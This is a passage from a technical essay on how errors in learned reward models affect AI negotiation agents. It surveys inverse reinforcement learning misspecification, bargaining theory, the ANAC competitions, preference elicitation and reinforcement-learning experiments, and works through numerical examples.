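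Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, including behaviour in which early choices affect later ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under the assumptions researchers usually make. They find this ambiguity harmless as long as the agent uses the learned reward in the environment that produced the data. They can guarantee nothing in a new environment, because reward functions that led to the same choices in the old environment may lead to different ones in the new one. For a negotiation agent, a new counterpart or deadline can be enough to make the environment new.

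The learner also has to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule for how choices follow from preferences. The simplest is optimality, under which the principal always takes the best action. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β sets how reliably the principal picks the better action. With two options and no later rounds, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Under maximal causal entropy, the principal trades some reward for more varied behaviour, and so tends to avoid plans that one slip would ruin, such as a journey with tight connections.

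People fit none of these models exactly, and learning the behavioural model from the same data does not reliably fix this. Skalse and Abate recount a 2018 impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann, in which a learner prefers simple explanations and infers both a person's preferences and their behavioural model from the same data. Some of its possible solutions will always be degenerate and miss what the person wants. The learner needs outside information, such as whether the principal haggles well.

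### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the learned reward goes wrong. Their weaker test requires the learned reward to have the same best strategies as the true reward, and their stronger test requires it to rank all strategies in the same order.

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification under either test. It fails the ranking test even when the principal is optimal, because someone who always takes the best option reveals nothing about the order of the rest. On the weaker test, the Boltzmann model tolerates almost any pattern of mistakes by the principal, provided the best action is always the most frequent one. On the ranking test, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. Maximal causal entropy likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on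 variety.

A negotiation agent probably needs the ranking. It seldom gets its principal's favourite deal, since the counterpart has to agree too, so it mostly chooses between compromises. If the camera buyer's agent knew only which deal was best, it would not know whether to give up the warranty or the discount.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, the number that says how much less a reward is worth if it comes one round later. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, find this somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose the factor fairly arbitrarily and may struggle to establish afterwards which value was right. They at first presumed that a nearly correct factor would give a nearly correct reward, but their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*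 (2024), proves that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all strategies the same way. However close the assumed factor is to the true one, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true reward, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and considers a reward function that adds 90 points for entering a second round of talks and takes away 100 for leaving it one round later. At 0.90 these terms cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. A principal with the extra terms would behave exactly like one without them, so the learner cannot rule them out, however much data it has. But if the principal's true factor is 0.95, the terms come to 90 − 95 = −5, and an agent that plans with the corrected factor and the learned reward will be too reluctant to enter a second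 round. If both terms are a thousand times larger, they still cancel at 0.90, but the error at 0.95 grows to 5,000. When the gap between the factors is smaller, a larger multiplier produces the same error.

This is a worst case, and a learner that favoured simple reward functions would be unlikely to add such terms. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, if the true reward is still among them. In many negotiations only the final contract matters, which would rule out rewards for entering or leaving a round. The error is then smaller. Suppose a principal is indifferent between $9,500 today and a better deal next month. If their monthly discount factor is 0.95, the later deal must be worth $10,000 to them. A learner that assumes 0.90 would put it at $10,556, which is 5.6% too high.

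The same theorems apply to a wrong model of how the environment responds to an action. In a recorded negotiation, much of the environment is the counterpart, so a mistake about past counterparts can lead to a mistake about what the principal wants. For example, if a buyer offered $450 and the learner wrongly believes the seller would have taken $420, the learner may conclude that the buyer doesn't mind paying more.

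In an experiment that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the behavioural model was wrong, but the errors shrank as the model improved. An agent can avoid part of the problem by asking its principal to compare finished deals that would start on the same day, since the answers don't depend on patience. The agent still needs to know how patient the principal is once it starts to bargain.

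### What a mistake about patience costs

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them, by a factor d1 for the party that proposes first and d2 for the other. If both parties know both factors, the responder accepts the first proposal, and the first proposer's share is:

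(1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

The proposer offers just enough that the responder gains nothing by refusing. With d1 = 0.95 and d2 = 0.90, a responder who refused could expect to get 34.5% by proposing next. That is worth 31% today, so the first proposer offers 31% and keeps 69%.

Suppose the first proposer is an agent that models its principal's factor as 0.90 when it is actually 0.95. The formula then gives 53%. On a sum of $10,000, the principal loses about $1,630. This small error has a large effect because it doubles the modelled loss from each round of delay, from 5% to 10%, and that loss determines how long a party can hold out.

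The 53% figure assumes that both sides act on the modelled value, but the counterpart has its own estimate of the principal's patience and may act on that instead. The next table gives the agent's share when it proposes first, both sides know that d2 is 0.90, and neither side revises its estimate of d1.

| | Counterpart assumes d1 is 0.90 | Counterpart assumes d1 is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts on 0.90 | 53% | 53% |
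| Agent acts on 0.95 | no deal | 69% |

An agent that thinks its principal is impatient gets 53% whatever the counterpart believes. It offers 47%, and a counterpart that would have settled for 31% accepts, so nobody discovers the mistake.

If the agent acts on 0.95 and the counterpart assumes 0.90, they can't agree. The agent offers 31%, but the counterpart won't accept less than 47%. The counterpart offers 47%, but the agent won't accept less than 66%. This happens whichever of them is right, so an agent with a perfect model of its own principal can still reach an impasse because the counterpart's model of that principal is wrong. In practice one of them would probably give way, but the agent can't tell from a refusal whether the counterpart has underestimated the principal's patience or is simply more patient itself.

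### Misjudging what the other side will refuse

A party that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets no second round in which to learn. The standard example is the ultimatum game, in which one party proposes a split of a sum and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a variant of this game in his 2020 essay *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. He argues that non-identifiability is a problem for modelling other agents as well as for learning human values. Different combinations of motives and strategies can produce the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but opposite behaviour in the next. Identification is weak when the behaviour these combinations predict differs, but too little for a realistic amount of data to tell them apart.

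Suppose an agent has to divide $100 with a counterpart that refused every offer below $40 in a long series of earlier deals. The counterpart may resent unfair splits and always refuse them, or it may have been protecting a reputation for toughness and would accept as little as $5 in a final deal that nobody else will hear about. Both explanations predict the same refusals, so by Bayes' rule, a thousand more refusals would not change their relative probability. The agent's choice would still depend on its initial assumption.

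Offering $40 secures $60 for the principal under either explanation. Offering $5 secures $95 if the counterpart was protecting its reputation, and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximizes the principal's expected payoff will therefore offer $5 if it assigns the reputation explanation a probability above 63%. If that explanation is wrong, the agent has underestimated what the counterpart demands and the deal fails, so the principal loses the $60 and the counterpart the $40 they would have received from the higher offer. If the agent instead overestimates the demand and offers $40 when $5 would have been accepted, the principal loses $35, all of which goes to the counterpart.

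The agent could distinguish between the two explanations by looking at one-off deals the counterpart has made, if it can find any. Clifton later proposed a more direct remedy called collaborative game specification, in which the two agents report their private models of the situation, combine them into one they both accept, and use it to work out a deal. In the example about patience, agreeing on any value of d1 would have prevented the impasse.

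But each side gains by reporting a model that favours it. If two parties have true discount factors of 0.90 and both report them honestly, the first proposer gets 53%. It gets 69% if it alone claims 0.95, and 34% if only the other side does. If both claim 0.95, it gets 51%, close to the honest result, but a party that stays honest while the other exaggerates does worse than if it had exaggerated too. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on bilateral trade suggests that better rules for combining the reports won't fully solve this. The proposal seems more promising for facts both sides can check, such as delivery times, than for patience or reservation values.

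### Agents trained on different standards of fairness

Two agents can know each other's preferences perfectly and still fail to agree because they have learned different ideas of a fair deal. Suppose one contract is worth 10 to the first party and 4 to the second, and another is worth 6 and 5. An agent trained to maximise the total will insist on the first contract, while one trained to do as well as possible for the worse-off party will insist on the second. Both standards are reasonable, but if neither agent gives way, both parties get nothing.

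Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when developers train such agents separately and let them interact only afterwards. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between two options and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Matching on one option gives the larger total reward, while matching on the other is better for the worse-off player. In another game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and always taking these maximises the total reward but benefits one player more. The other player can make the rewards more equal by sometimes taking a coin reserved for them alone.

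Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the two comparison games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents that shared a standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that didn't share one did much worse. In the grid game, some agents treated a partner's attempt to even things out as cheating and punished it.

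Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive policies, which give each agent a set of acceptable standards. The agent starts with one of them. If its counterpart seems to be following a different standard from the set, the agent picks again at random instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour that none of its standards would justify. In the repeated matching game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. In the grid game, results also improved significantly when at least one agent was adaptive.

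Flexible agents can be exploited, however. In the example with two contracts, a flexible agent for the first party that meets a rigid agent for the second gets the second contract, worth 6 to its principal instead of 10. That is better than no agreement, so flexibility is the better response to a rigid counterpart. But a developer who expects flexible counterparts has a reason to build a rigid agent, and if two developers both reason this way, their agents cannot agree. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation as fundamental, and adaptive policies do not remove it.

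Every agent in the grid game, and every punishing agent in the matching game, knew the other's rewards exactly, so these failures are not evidence about reward error. They do show that correcting reward models would not prevent all such failures. Reward errors might also add to them, because an agent with a wrong model of its counterpart could mistake a reasonable demand for cheating even when both sides share a standard.

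### Contracts with a party that has wrong beliefs

Contract theory studies how a client should pay a contractor whose effort the client cannot see. Two recent papers, which call the client the principal, examine what happens when the contractor has wrong beliefs about the outcomes of its actions or how those actions change the situation. Neither paper models a party with a wrong reward function, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy.

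Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, use an equilibrium concept that helps explain why learning can leave an error in place. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the contractor holds whichever of its possible beliefs best fits the outcomes it sees, and acts optimally given that belief. Because those outcomes depend on its actions, a contractor that always works hard never observes what slacking would have produced, and can go on being wrong about it. Li and Oikonomou prove that with two possible actions, the contractor's behaviour settles into such an equilibrium under mild conditions. With three or more actions, its behaviour may never settle.

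They also show that a tiny error can cause a large loss. In their example, a project can be worth 0, 1 or 2 to the client. Hard work costs the contractor 0.6 and gives an 86% chance of a result worth 1, while slacking costs nothing and gives a 14% chance. A result worth 2 is extremely rare and can happen only if the contractor works hard.

If the contractor knows that only hard work can produce the rare result, the client can promise a huge bonus for that result and nothing otherwise. Slacking can never earn the bonus, so it only has to average 0.6 when the contractor works hard, and the client keeps 0.86 − 0.6 = 0.26. If the contractor wrongly thinks slacking is just as likely to produce the rare result, the bonus gives it no reason to work, and the client has to pay for the ordinary success instead. Hard work raises the chance of that success by 72 percentage points, so the payment must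 be at least 0.6 / 0.72 = 0.83. The client pays it 86% of the time, at an average cost of 0.717, and keeps 0.143. The client therefore keeps at least 1.81 times as much when the contractor's belief is correct, however rare the result is, and so however small the error.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. This example depends on a contract few clients would sign, because if the best result happened once in a thousand projects, the bonus would have to be 600 times the value of an ordinary success. The error doesn't destroy any value here, since the contractor still works and the 0.117 that the client loses goes to the contractor. But if hard work cost 0.61, the client would do better to pay nothing and let the contractor slack off, and the joint gain would fall from 0.25 to 0.14.

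A client that knew what the contractor believed could at least choose the best contract for those beliefs. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a client that tries to learn them over 200 episodes with the same contractor. The contractor has a wrong model of how its actions change the situation. The client knows the true dynamics and has a list of about 300 models the contractor might hold, each with a probability. In each episode, it draws a model according to these probabilities, offers the cheapest contract that would work if the contractor held that model, and updates the probabilities from the contractor's actions. The outcomes of those actions add no information about the contractor's model, because they follow the true dynamics whatever the contractor believes.

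When the contractor's actual model was on the list and each episode had three steps, the client's estimate converged to it. With one step per episode, the client saw too little of the contractor's behaviour, and in some trials it kept giving weight to wrong models. When the researchers took the contractor's model off the list, the estimate no longer converged, although the list still contained a very close substitute. Yılmaz and colleagues also found that small differences between models could make the client perform much worse, while some models that were further from the truth did about as well. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does, as in the example of the machine and the storeroom. These results come from simulations with five states and three actions, and the paper does not prove that the method converges in general.

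The contractor's mistake could benefit the client. The client promised more than it would have promised a contractor with the correct model, but paid out less, because the contractor overestimated how often it would earn the promised payments. In Li and Oikonomou's example, the mistaken party gained instead. A wrong belief seems to hurt its holder when the other side knows about it and can write terms that look better than they are. That would be a concern for a widely used negotiation agent, since a counterpart that met thousands of copies would have many chances to learn their shared errors.

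## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

The examples so far were small enough to work out by hand how much utility the principal loses when the agent's model is wrong. A contract with thousands of possible combinations of terms requires simulation. The experimenter writes the principal's true utility function, shows the agent only part of it, lets the agent negotiate, and then scores the deal with the true function. A real principal's deal can't be scored this way, because nobody has that person's true function.

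The experimenter can also rerun the same agent with more information about the function and see how much the deals improve. In nearly all of these simulations, the agent's information is incomplete but correct. The simulations therefore measure what an agent loses by knowing too little, and give only indirect evidence about an agent that has learned something false.

### The 2019 negotiation league

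The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is a yearly contest, begun in 2010, in which research teams enter programs that bargain with one another. Most negotiation agents of that period started with a complete description of their principal's preferences, but in 2019 the organisers of the main league withheld this description.

*Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which each agent received a ranking of some of the possible deals, from worst to best, with no numbers attached. The organisers drew these rankings at random from older scenarios for which they had the full utility function, a weighted sum. A shorter ranking left the agent more uncertain. According to the contest's official page, *Tenth International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition*, the agents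 also knew nothing about their opponents' preferences or strategies. An agent that closed a deal scored the deal's true utility, regardless of its own estimate.

The leading entrants fitted their utility functions in different ways. SAGA used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate functions, recombines and alters the best, and discards the rest. It scored each candidate by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. AgentGG used frequency statistics, and winkyAgent used gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the numbers in the function to reduce its error on the ranking.

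Each of the 21 agents met every other agent five times in each scenario. AgentGG won with an average true utility of 0.76, ahead of KakeSoba with 0.74 and SAGA with 0.73. The weakest entrant averaged 0.32. winkyAgent won a separate prize for the highest average product of the two sides' utilities, although it came seventh on its own utility. AgentGG came fifth on the product.

Aydoğan and colleagues take the top scores as a sign that a partial ranking can reveal enough of the true utility function. That is plausible, but the league had no matching tournament in which the same agents were given the full function. AgentGG fell 0.24 short of its principal's ideal, and some of that shortfall was unavoidable because opponents had to get something too. The results don't show how much of the rest came from a wrong estimate and how much from poor bidding, and they don't separate short rankings from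 long ones.

The organisers next asked how little information an agent could manage with. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes the 2020 contest, in which agents started with a partial ranking and could ask the user for more information in exchange for a penalty. Each agent ran two processes in parallel, one to question the user and one to negotiate.

### Fitting a utility function to a ranking

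Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, had already measured how the amount of information affects the estimate. Their scenario is a cooperative of households that trade energy. A deal sets the type of energy and how much of it one household buys from or sells to another in each of four periods, which gives 7,203 possible deals.

The method assumes that utility is additive, so that each term of the contract contributes a fixed amount whatever the other terms are:

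u(deal) = φ1(term 1) + φ2(term 2) + … + φ5(term 5)

Each φ combines the importance of an issue with how good a particular term is on that issue. The agent has to estimate one φ for every possible term, or 31 in total for the 7,203 deals.

Each neighbouring pair in the ranking gives a constraint, since the better deal should have at least as much utility as the worse one. The constraints may conflict, so the method lets the function violate them at a price. The violation, or slack, for a pair is z, and the agent chooses the numbers that solve this problem:

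Minimise the total of all z, with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ u(worse deal) − u(better deal)

No φ may be negative. The agent could still satisfy these constraints by setting every φ to zero. Tsimpoukis and colleagues therefore add the constraint that the principal's favourite deal has a utility of 1, so the agent has to know which deal that is. Everything in the problem is linear, so standard linear programming software can solve it.

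The camera purchase shows that a single ranking can fit many different preferences. The price is either $450 or $500, with or without a warranty. The buyer ranks $450 with the warranty first, then $450 without it, $500 with it, and $500 without it. If the higher price and the missing warranty are each worth zero and the best offer is worth 1, the values of the lower price and the warranty must add up to 1, and the lower price must be worth at least as much as the warranty. Any value from 0.5 to 1 for the lower price fits the ranking exactly. In money, the warranty could be worth anything from nothing to $50, while its true value to this buyer is $40.

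If one more comparison shows that the buyer prefers $500 with the warranty to $470 without it, and each dollar matters equally, the warranty is worth between $30 and $50 to the buyer. It costs the seller only $15, so the agent now has enough information to keep it in the deal. Without that comparison, the method can return any function that fits. Because the constraints allow ties, even a function that values every deal equally has zero slack, so the estimate partly depends on which solution the software happens to find.

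In the simulations, this ambiguity mattered little when the rankings were longer. With about 50 comparisons, or 0.7% of the 7,202 needed for a complete ranking, the estimated order of all 7,203 deals was almost identical to the true one. So few comparisons were enough because the preferences are additive, which leaves the agent only 31 numbers to estimate. A smaller version of the scenario, with 147 deals, needed nearly as many comparisons because the agent still had to estimate 17 numbers.

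Tsimpoukis and colleagues compared the linear programme with a simpler benchmark that gives a term more points when the deals containing it rank higher. They tested both in a 180-round negotiation, using an agent that lowers its demands on a fixed timetable. With 50 comparisons, the agent's target utilities differed from those of an agent with the true function by a total of 0.120 under the linear programme and 2.564 under the benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference per round was less than 0.001 for the linear programme and about 0.014 for the benchmark.

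The opponent in this test never accepted an offer, which let the researchers observe the full series of offers. But no negotiation ended in a deal, so the claim that the agent negotiates well is based only on what it asked for.

A learned reward model can correlate well with the true utilities over all possible deals and still contain an error that greatly lowers the principal's utility. When the agent knew how good each term was but gave all five issues equal weight, the correlation was above 0.7 without any comparisons. In the example of the machine and the storeroom, changing the weight on the hours from 0.41 to 0.39 leaves nearly all divisions in the same order but lowers the principal's true utility from 0.75 to 0.25.

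### Learning from one answer at a time

In *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag (2019) tested their agent in negotiations that ended in deals. The agent asks its principal to compare two deals at a time and tracks how uncertain it still is about the principal's preferences.

A Gaussian process gives every deal a bell-shaped distribution of possible scores. It also gives every pair of deals a covariance, which determines how much information about one deal changes the estimate for the other. The simulation has ten deals, numbered 0 to 9 and arranged on a line with similar deals close together. At the start, each deal has an expected score of zero and a variance of 0.5. The covariance is 0.3 for neighbours, 0.2 for deals two steps apart, 0.1 for three steps and zero beyond that.

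After each answer, the agent updates the expected score of every deal x:

new score(x) = old score(x) + B × [k(x, preferred deal) − k(x, other deal)]

k is the covariance, and B is a positive number that is larger when the answer was more surprising. The update raises the scores of deals similar to the preferred one and lowers the scores of deals similar to the other. The agent also becomes more certain about the deals involved. If the principal has no preference between the two, a separate version of the update moves their scores closer together.

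Suppose the agent asks about deals 3 and 6, and the principal prefers 3. The agent raises its estimate for deal 3 by 0.4B and for the neighbouring deal 2 by 0.3B. It lowers its estimate for deal 6 by 0.4B and for the neighbouring deal 7 by 0.3B. But in the simulation's true utility function, deal 7 is the principal's favourite, with a utility of 10, and deal 2 has a utility of only 4. A truthful answer has made the agent prefer deal 2 to deal 7, because similar deals are not always similarly good. Further answers can correct this.

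The agent turns scores into utilities by estimating each deal's rank. A deal's utility is the number of deals it equals or beats, including itself, so the favourite of the ten deals gets 10. To calculate a deal's expected rank, the agent adds up the probabilities that it beats each of the others.

The agent keeps a similar model of the counterpart's preferences to estimate whether an offer will succeed. An offer's expected reward is its expected rank multiplied by the probability of acceptance. Before making an offer, the agent considers each question it could still ask. It calculates the reward of its best move after every possible answer, averages these rewards, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts a percentage for bothering the principal. If the best question has a higher expected reward than negotiating immediately, the agent asks it and repeats the calculation. Otherwise,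 it makes or accepts an offer.

Leahu and colleagues varied how much utility is lost with each question, running 100 simulated negotiations per setting. Their scores include this loss, so a smaller loss per question raises the score even if the deal stays the same. The last column of the table below approximately corrects for this by dividing each score by the share of utility left after the average number of questions.

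| Utility kept after each question | Average number of questions | Score after costs | Approximate true utility of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.8 | 6.54 | 6.9 |
| 98% | 4.3 | 6.89 | 7.5 |
| 99% | 6.4 | 7.26 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 7.66 | 7.7 |

The deals improved clearly when the agent asked its principal four questions instead of two, but hardly improved after six. With complete knowledge of both sides, the same bargaining strategy would have reached 8. Leahu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to what the agent didn't know about the counterpart, which it couldn't have learned by asking the principal.

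The choice of questions seems to matter at least as much as their number. An agent that randomly chose its questions and when to stop asked 4.1 questions on average when they were free, and scored only 4.80. Its low score was probably partly due to stopping too early in some negotiations.

### When a question is worth asking

A question has a cost even if no money changes hands, because principals get tired of answering. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, define the benefit of a question by what the answer would do to the negotiation:

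Value of a question = expected utility of the best plan after the answer − expected utility of the best plan now

The agent should ask the question with the largest surplus of value over cost, and stop asking when no question has a surplus.

The two firms are again dividing machine hours and storeroom space. The principal's weights on hours and space are either 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.3 and 0.7, and its agent assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. The counterpart's weights are still 0.4 and 0.6, and the agents again agree on the Nash bargaining solution.

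If the agent bargains as though its principal mainly wants space, it gets five sixths of the space. This is worth 0.583 if the guess is right and 0.25 if it is wrong, an average of 0.417. If it uses the averaged weights, 0.5 and 0.5, it gets all the hours, which are worth either 0.7 or 0.3, an average of 0.50. If it asks the principal first, it gets all the hours for a principal who wants hours and five sixths of the space for one who wants space, an average of 0.642. Asking therefore gains the principal 0.142 over bargaining on the averaged weights. The counterpart loses 0.05 on average, so the joint gain rises by 0.092.

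An agent that already has a good idea of the answer gains less by asking. If it assigns a probability p of at least 0.5 to its principal mainly wanting hours, averaging still gets it all the hours, and the gain from asking is (1 − p) × 0.283. If asking subtracts 0.05 from that gain, the agent should stop asking once p is above 0.82.

If the principal gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking yields 0.568 on average, so the question is worth 0.068, less than half as much as it is when the answers are reliable. The league and the simulations by Tsimpoukis and by Leahu all used answers that agreed with the true utility function, although Leahu's update rule allows for mistakes.

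The counterpart's likely reaction matters too. In an example from Baarslag and Kaisers, an agent for a homeowner called Alice can offer a neighbour two energy deals, one after the other if necessary. One deal is safe, with a known utility below 0.75. The other could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1 to Alice, and the agent can ask her whether it is worth more than 0.75.

Suppose the safe deal is worth 0.70. Without asking Alice, the agent should offer the uncertain deal first, because its average value is higher, at 0.75. If the agent asks and Alice says no, that average drops to 0.625, and the agent should offer the safe deal first. The order only matters if the neighbour would accept either deal. With a 50% chance that Alice says no, and acceptance probabilities of 90% for the safe deal and 50% for the uncertain one, the question is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.017. If the safe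 deal were worth 0.60, the agent would offer the uncertain one first whatever Alice answered, so the question would be worth nothing.

Real negotiations allow far more than two plans. Baarslag and Kaisers have the agent build a list of offers by repeatedly adding the deal that most improves the expected result, then sort the list from best to worst for the principal. They prove that this method finds the best next question. The calculation assumes that the chance of the counterpart accepting one offer is independent of the others, although in a real negotiation a refusal often shows how the counterpart is likely to respond to other offers.

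Under this rule, the agent also considers only one question ahead. If the answers to two questions would be useful together but neither would change the plan alone, the agent asks neither question. Planning a whole series of questions generally takes too much computation. Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule with several questions in a row and found that it still worked well.

Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation During Negotiation*, let the agent decide at every stage whether to ask the user about a deal, not only before the offers begin. The agent can then skip questions about deals that the counterpart has already ruled out. The method adapts Pandora's rule, a rule for choosing which closed boxes to pay to open when only one of the prizes found can be kept. Here the boxes are possible deals, and opening one means asking the user what it is worth.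 Each box has a threshold, the value of the best prize so far at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals the cost. The searcher opens the box with the highest threshold and stops when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining threshold. For example, if a deal is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1 and learning its exact value costs 0.01, its threshold is 0.9. Combined with well-known bargaining strategies, the method significantly outperformed other ways of deciding when to ask.

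Researchers disagree somewhat over what a good question should achieve. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* looks for the series of questions that most reduces the agent's uncertainty about the utility function. Baarslag and Kaisers argue that this kind of measure is poorly suited to negotiation, because only a few of the possible deals are likely to be signed. Once the camera buyer's agent has learned that the warranty is worth at least $30, narrowing the range further won't change its decision to include it. Reducing overall uncertainty makes more sense if the agent will use the same model in many negotiations it can't foresee.

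### A wrong model of the counterpart

*Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) simulates an agent that is wrong about the other player. In this game, two players each claim part of a sum without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the sum, both players get what they claimed, and otherwise they get nothing. The simulated players divided 10 Czech crowns in each of 60 rounds.

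The counterpart followed a script based on experiments with people and adjusted its claim in response to the previous round. The agent's model of this script had the right form but assumed three times the actual amount of random variation. When the agent couldn't revise the model, it earned 131 crowns on average and the counterpart earned 142, with compatible claims in only 52% of rounds. An agent that started with no information about the counterpart and learned from its claims did better, earning 181 crowns to the counterpart's 185, with compatible claims in 66% of rounds.

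Learning raised the agent's earnings by more than a third, but the agent didn't earn more than the script. The averages appear to come from one game at each of eleven settings, so the small difference between 181 and 185 means little.

Across those eleven settings, the agent's own reward also varied in how it weighted the money the agent earned against a penalty for the gap between the total claimed and the sum available. With the fixed wrong model, the agent earned most, 218 crowns, when its reward contained only the penalty. The counterpart then made 269. Fewer claims collided, which probably explains the gain. The agent earned least, 84 crowns, when the two had equal weight. A reward that differed from what the principal wanted thus partly made up for the error in the counterpart model.

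The learning agent earned between 170 and 190 crowns at every setting. Learning protected it from a badly chosen reward, although it never earned the 218 crowns that the luckiest combination of errors produced. When both players learned and planned ahead, they averaged 267 crowns each, and 30 practice rounds raised this to 282. With an equal split, each could have earned at most 300.

### What scripted opponents and additive utilities leave out

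Scripted opponents make simulations easy to repeat, but they don't look for weaknesses. A seller that lowers its price on a fixed schedule won't detect that the buyer's agent wrongly assigns no value to the warranty, so the simulation misses any loss that depends on an opponent exploiting the error.

*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) shows that the opponent can change what an agent learns to do. The agents learned to exploit opponents whose offers depended only on the time left. Against opponents that responded to their offers, they learned to cooperate, and sometimes made threats that they would not have benefited from carrying out. Chang gave the agents correct preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of reward error, but it suggests that an agent's loss from a wrong model could be very different against an opponent that responds to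 its offers. The 2019 league is better evidence on this point because each agent met twenty others with different strategies, though those agents were also guessing what their own principals wanted.

Additive utility functions raise a more basic problem, because many preferences depend on combinations. Chang gives the example of auctions in which several items are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Tsimpoukis and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences would need different estimation methods and new kinds of questions.

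They also suggest that slack left over in the linear programme can reveal mistaken answers. If no additive function fits the ranking, they conclude that the principal must have made an inconsistent comparison. But the principal may have answered every question correctly and have non-additive preferences. A worse problem is that an additive function can fit every answer and still be badly wrong.

Suppose a firm needs the machine and the storeroom together, because it has nowhere else to keep what the machine makes. Having both is worth 1, the machine alone 0.1, the storeroom alone 0.05, and neither 0. The firm ranks all four possibilities truthfully. In any additive function, the values of each alone add up to at least the value of having both. The machine ranks higher, so its estimated value must be at least 0.5, five times the true figure. The slack is zero, so the agent has no warning against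 giving up the storeroom for a modest concession elsewhere.

The Gaussian-process model doesn't assume additivity, but its utilities are ranks, so it would rate the machine alone at 3 out of 4. The firm has already ranked all four outcomes, so comparing them further couldn't correct either model. A question about risk could, because the firm would rather have a 20% chance of getting both than the machine alone for certain. That answer rules out any value above 0.2 for the machine alone.

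## Training experiments with an imperfect reward

Most of the simulated agents in the last section bargained by rules their designers wrote, and the uncertainty was about what their principals wanted. Reinforcement learning shapes how the agent bargains, so a mistake in the training reward can affect its behavior in every later negotiation.

In nearly all the negotiation experiments below, the agent knows its principal's true preferences. The researchers changed the training reward or the partner the agent practised with. The results are therefore direct evidence about faulty training, but only indirect evidence about agents that misunderstand their principals.

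### How an agent learns from a score

Training proceeds in episodes. In each one, the agent receives a scenario, including what the possible deals are worth to its principal, and bargains with a practice partner until they agree or the talks fail. It then gets a score. If the score beats the agent's recent average, the training algorithm makes every move in that episode slightly more likely in future. If the score is below average, the algorithm makes them less likely:

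change in parameters = step size × (score − average score) × gradient of log P(moves)

P is the probability that the agent gave to the moves it made. If an agent that usually earns 6 points earns 8 after refusing to concede, it becomes a little more likely to refuse again. It also becomes a little more likely to repeat any pleasantries it happened to use, and these chance effects take many more episodes to average out.

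What the agent learns this way depends on the score and the partner. If the partner gives in to unreasonable demands, the agent learns to make them. If a ruinous deal scores the same as a sensible refusal, the agent has no incentive to prefer the refusal. Even when the score equals the principal's true utility, the agent can negotiate poorly with people who behave differently from its training partner.

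General-purpose language models may already have been trained on a reward that is wrong for negotiation. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that the models' earlier training rewards fluency and agreeableness, which suit a negotiator badly. In their tournament of five models, the buyer that conceded fastest, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, closed 86% of the deals that could have benefited both sides and kept 24% of the gains in them. The slowest to concede, OpenAI's o3, closed 98% and kept 47%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that agreeableness caused Gemini's worse results.

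### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential experiment from Facebook's AI laboratory. Pairs of online workers chatted to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole collection. Players who failed to agree got no points. The researchers collected 5,808 of these dialogues and trained a neural network to imitate them.

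The imitator wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues then trained a copy of it by reinforcement learning, with the points the copy earned as the reward. The copy negotiated against the original imitator, which they kept fixed because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. For the same reason, they followed every four reinforcement updates with one update on the human dialogues.

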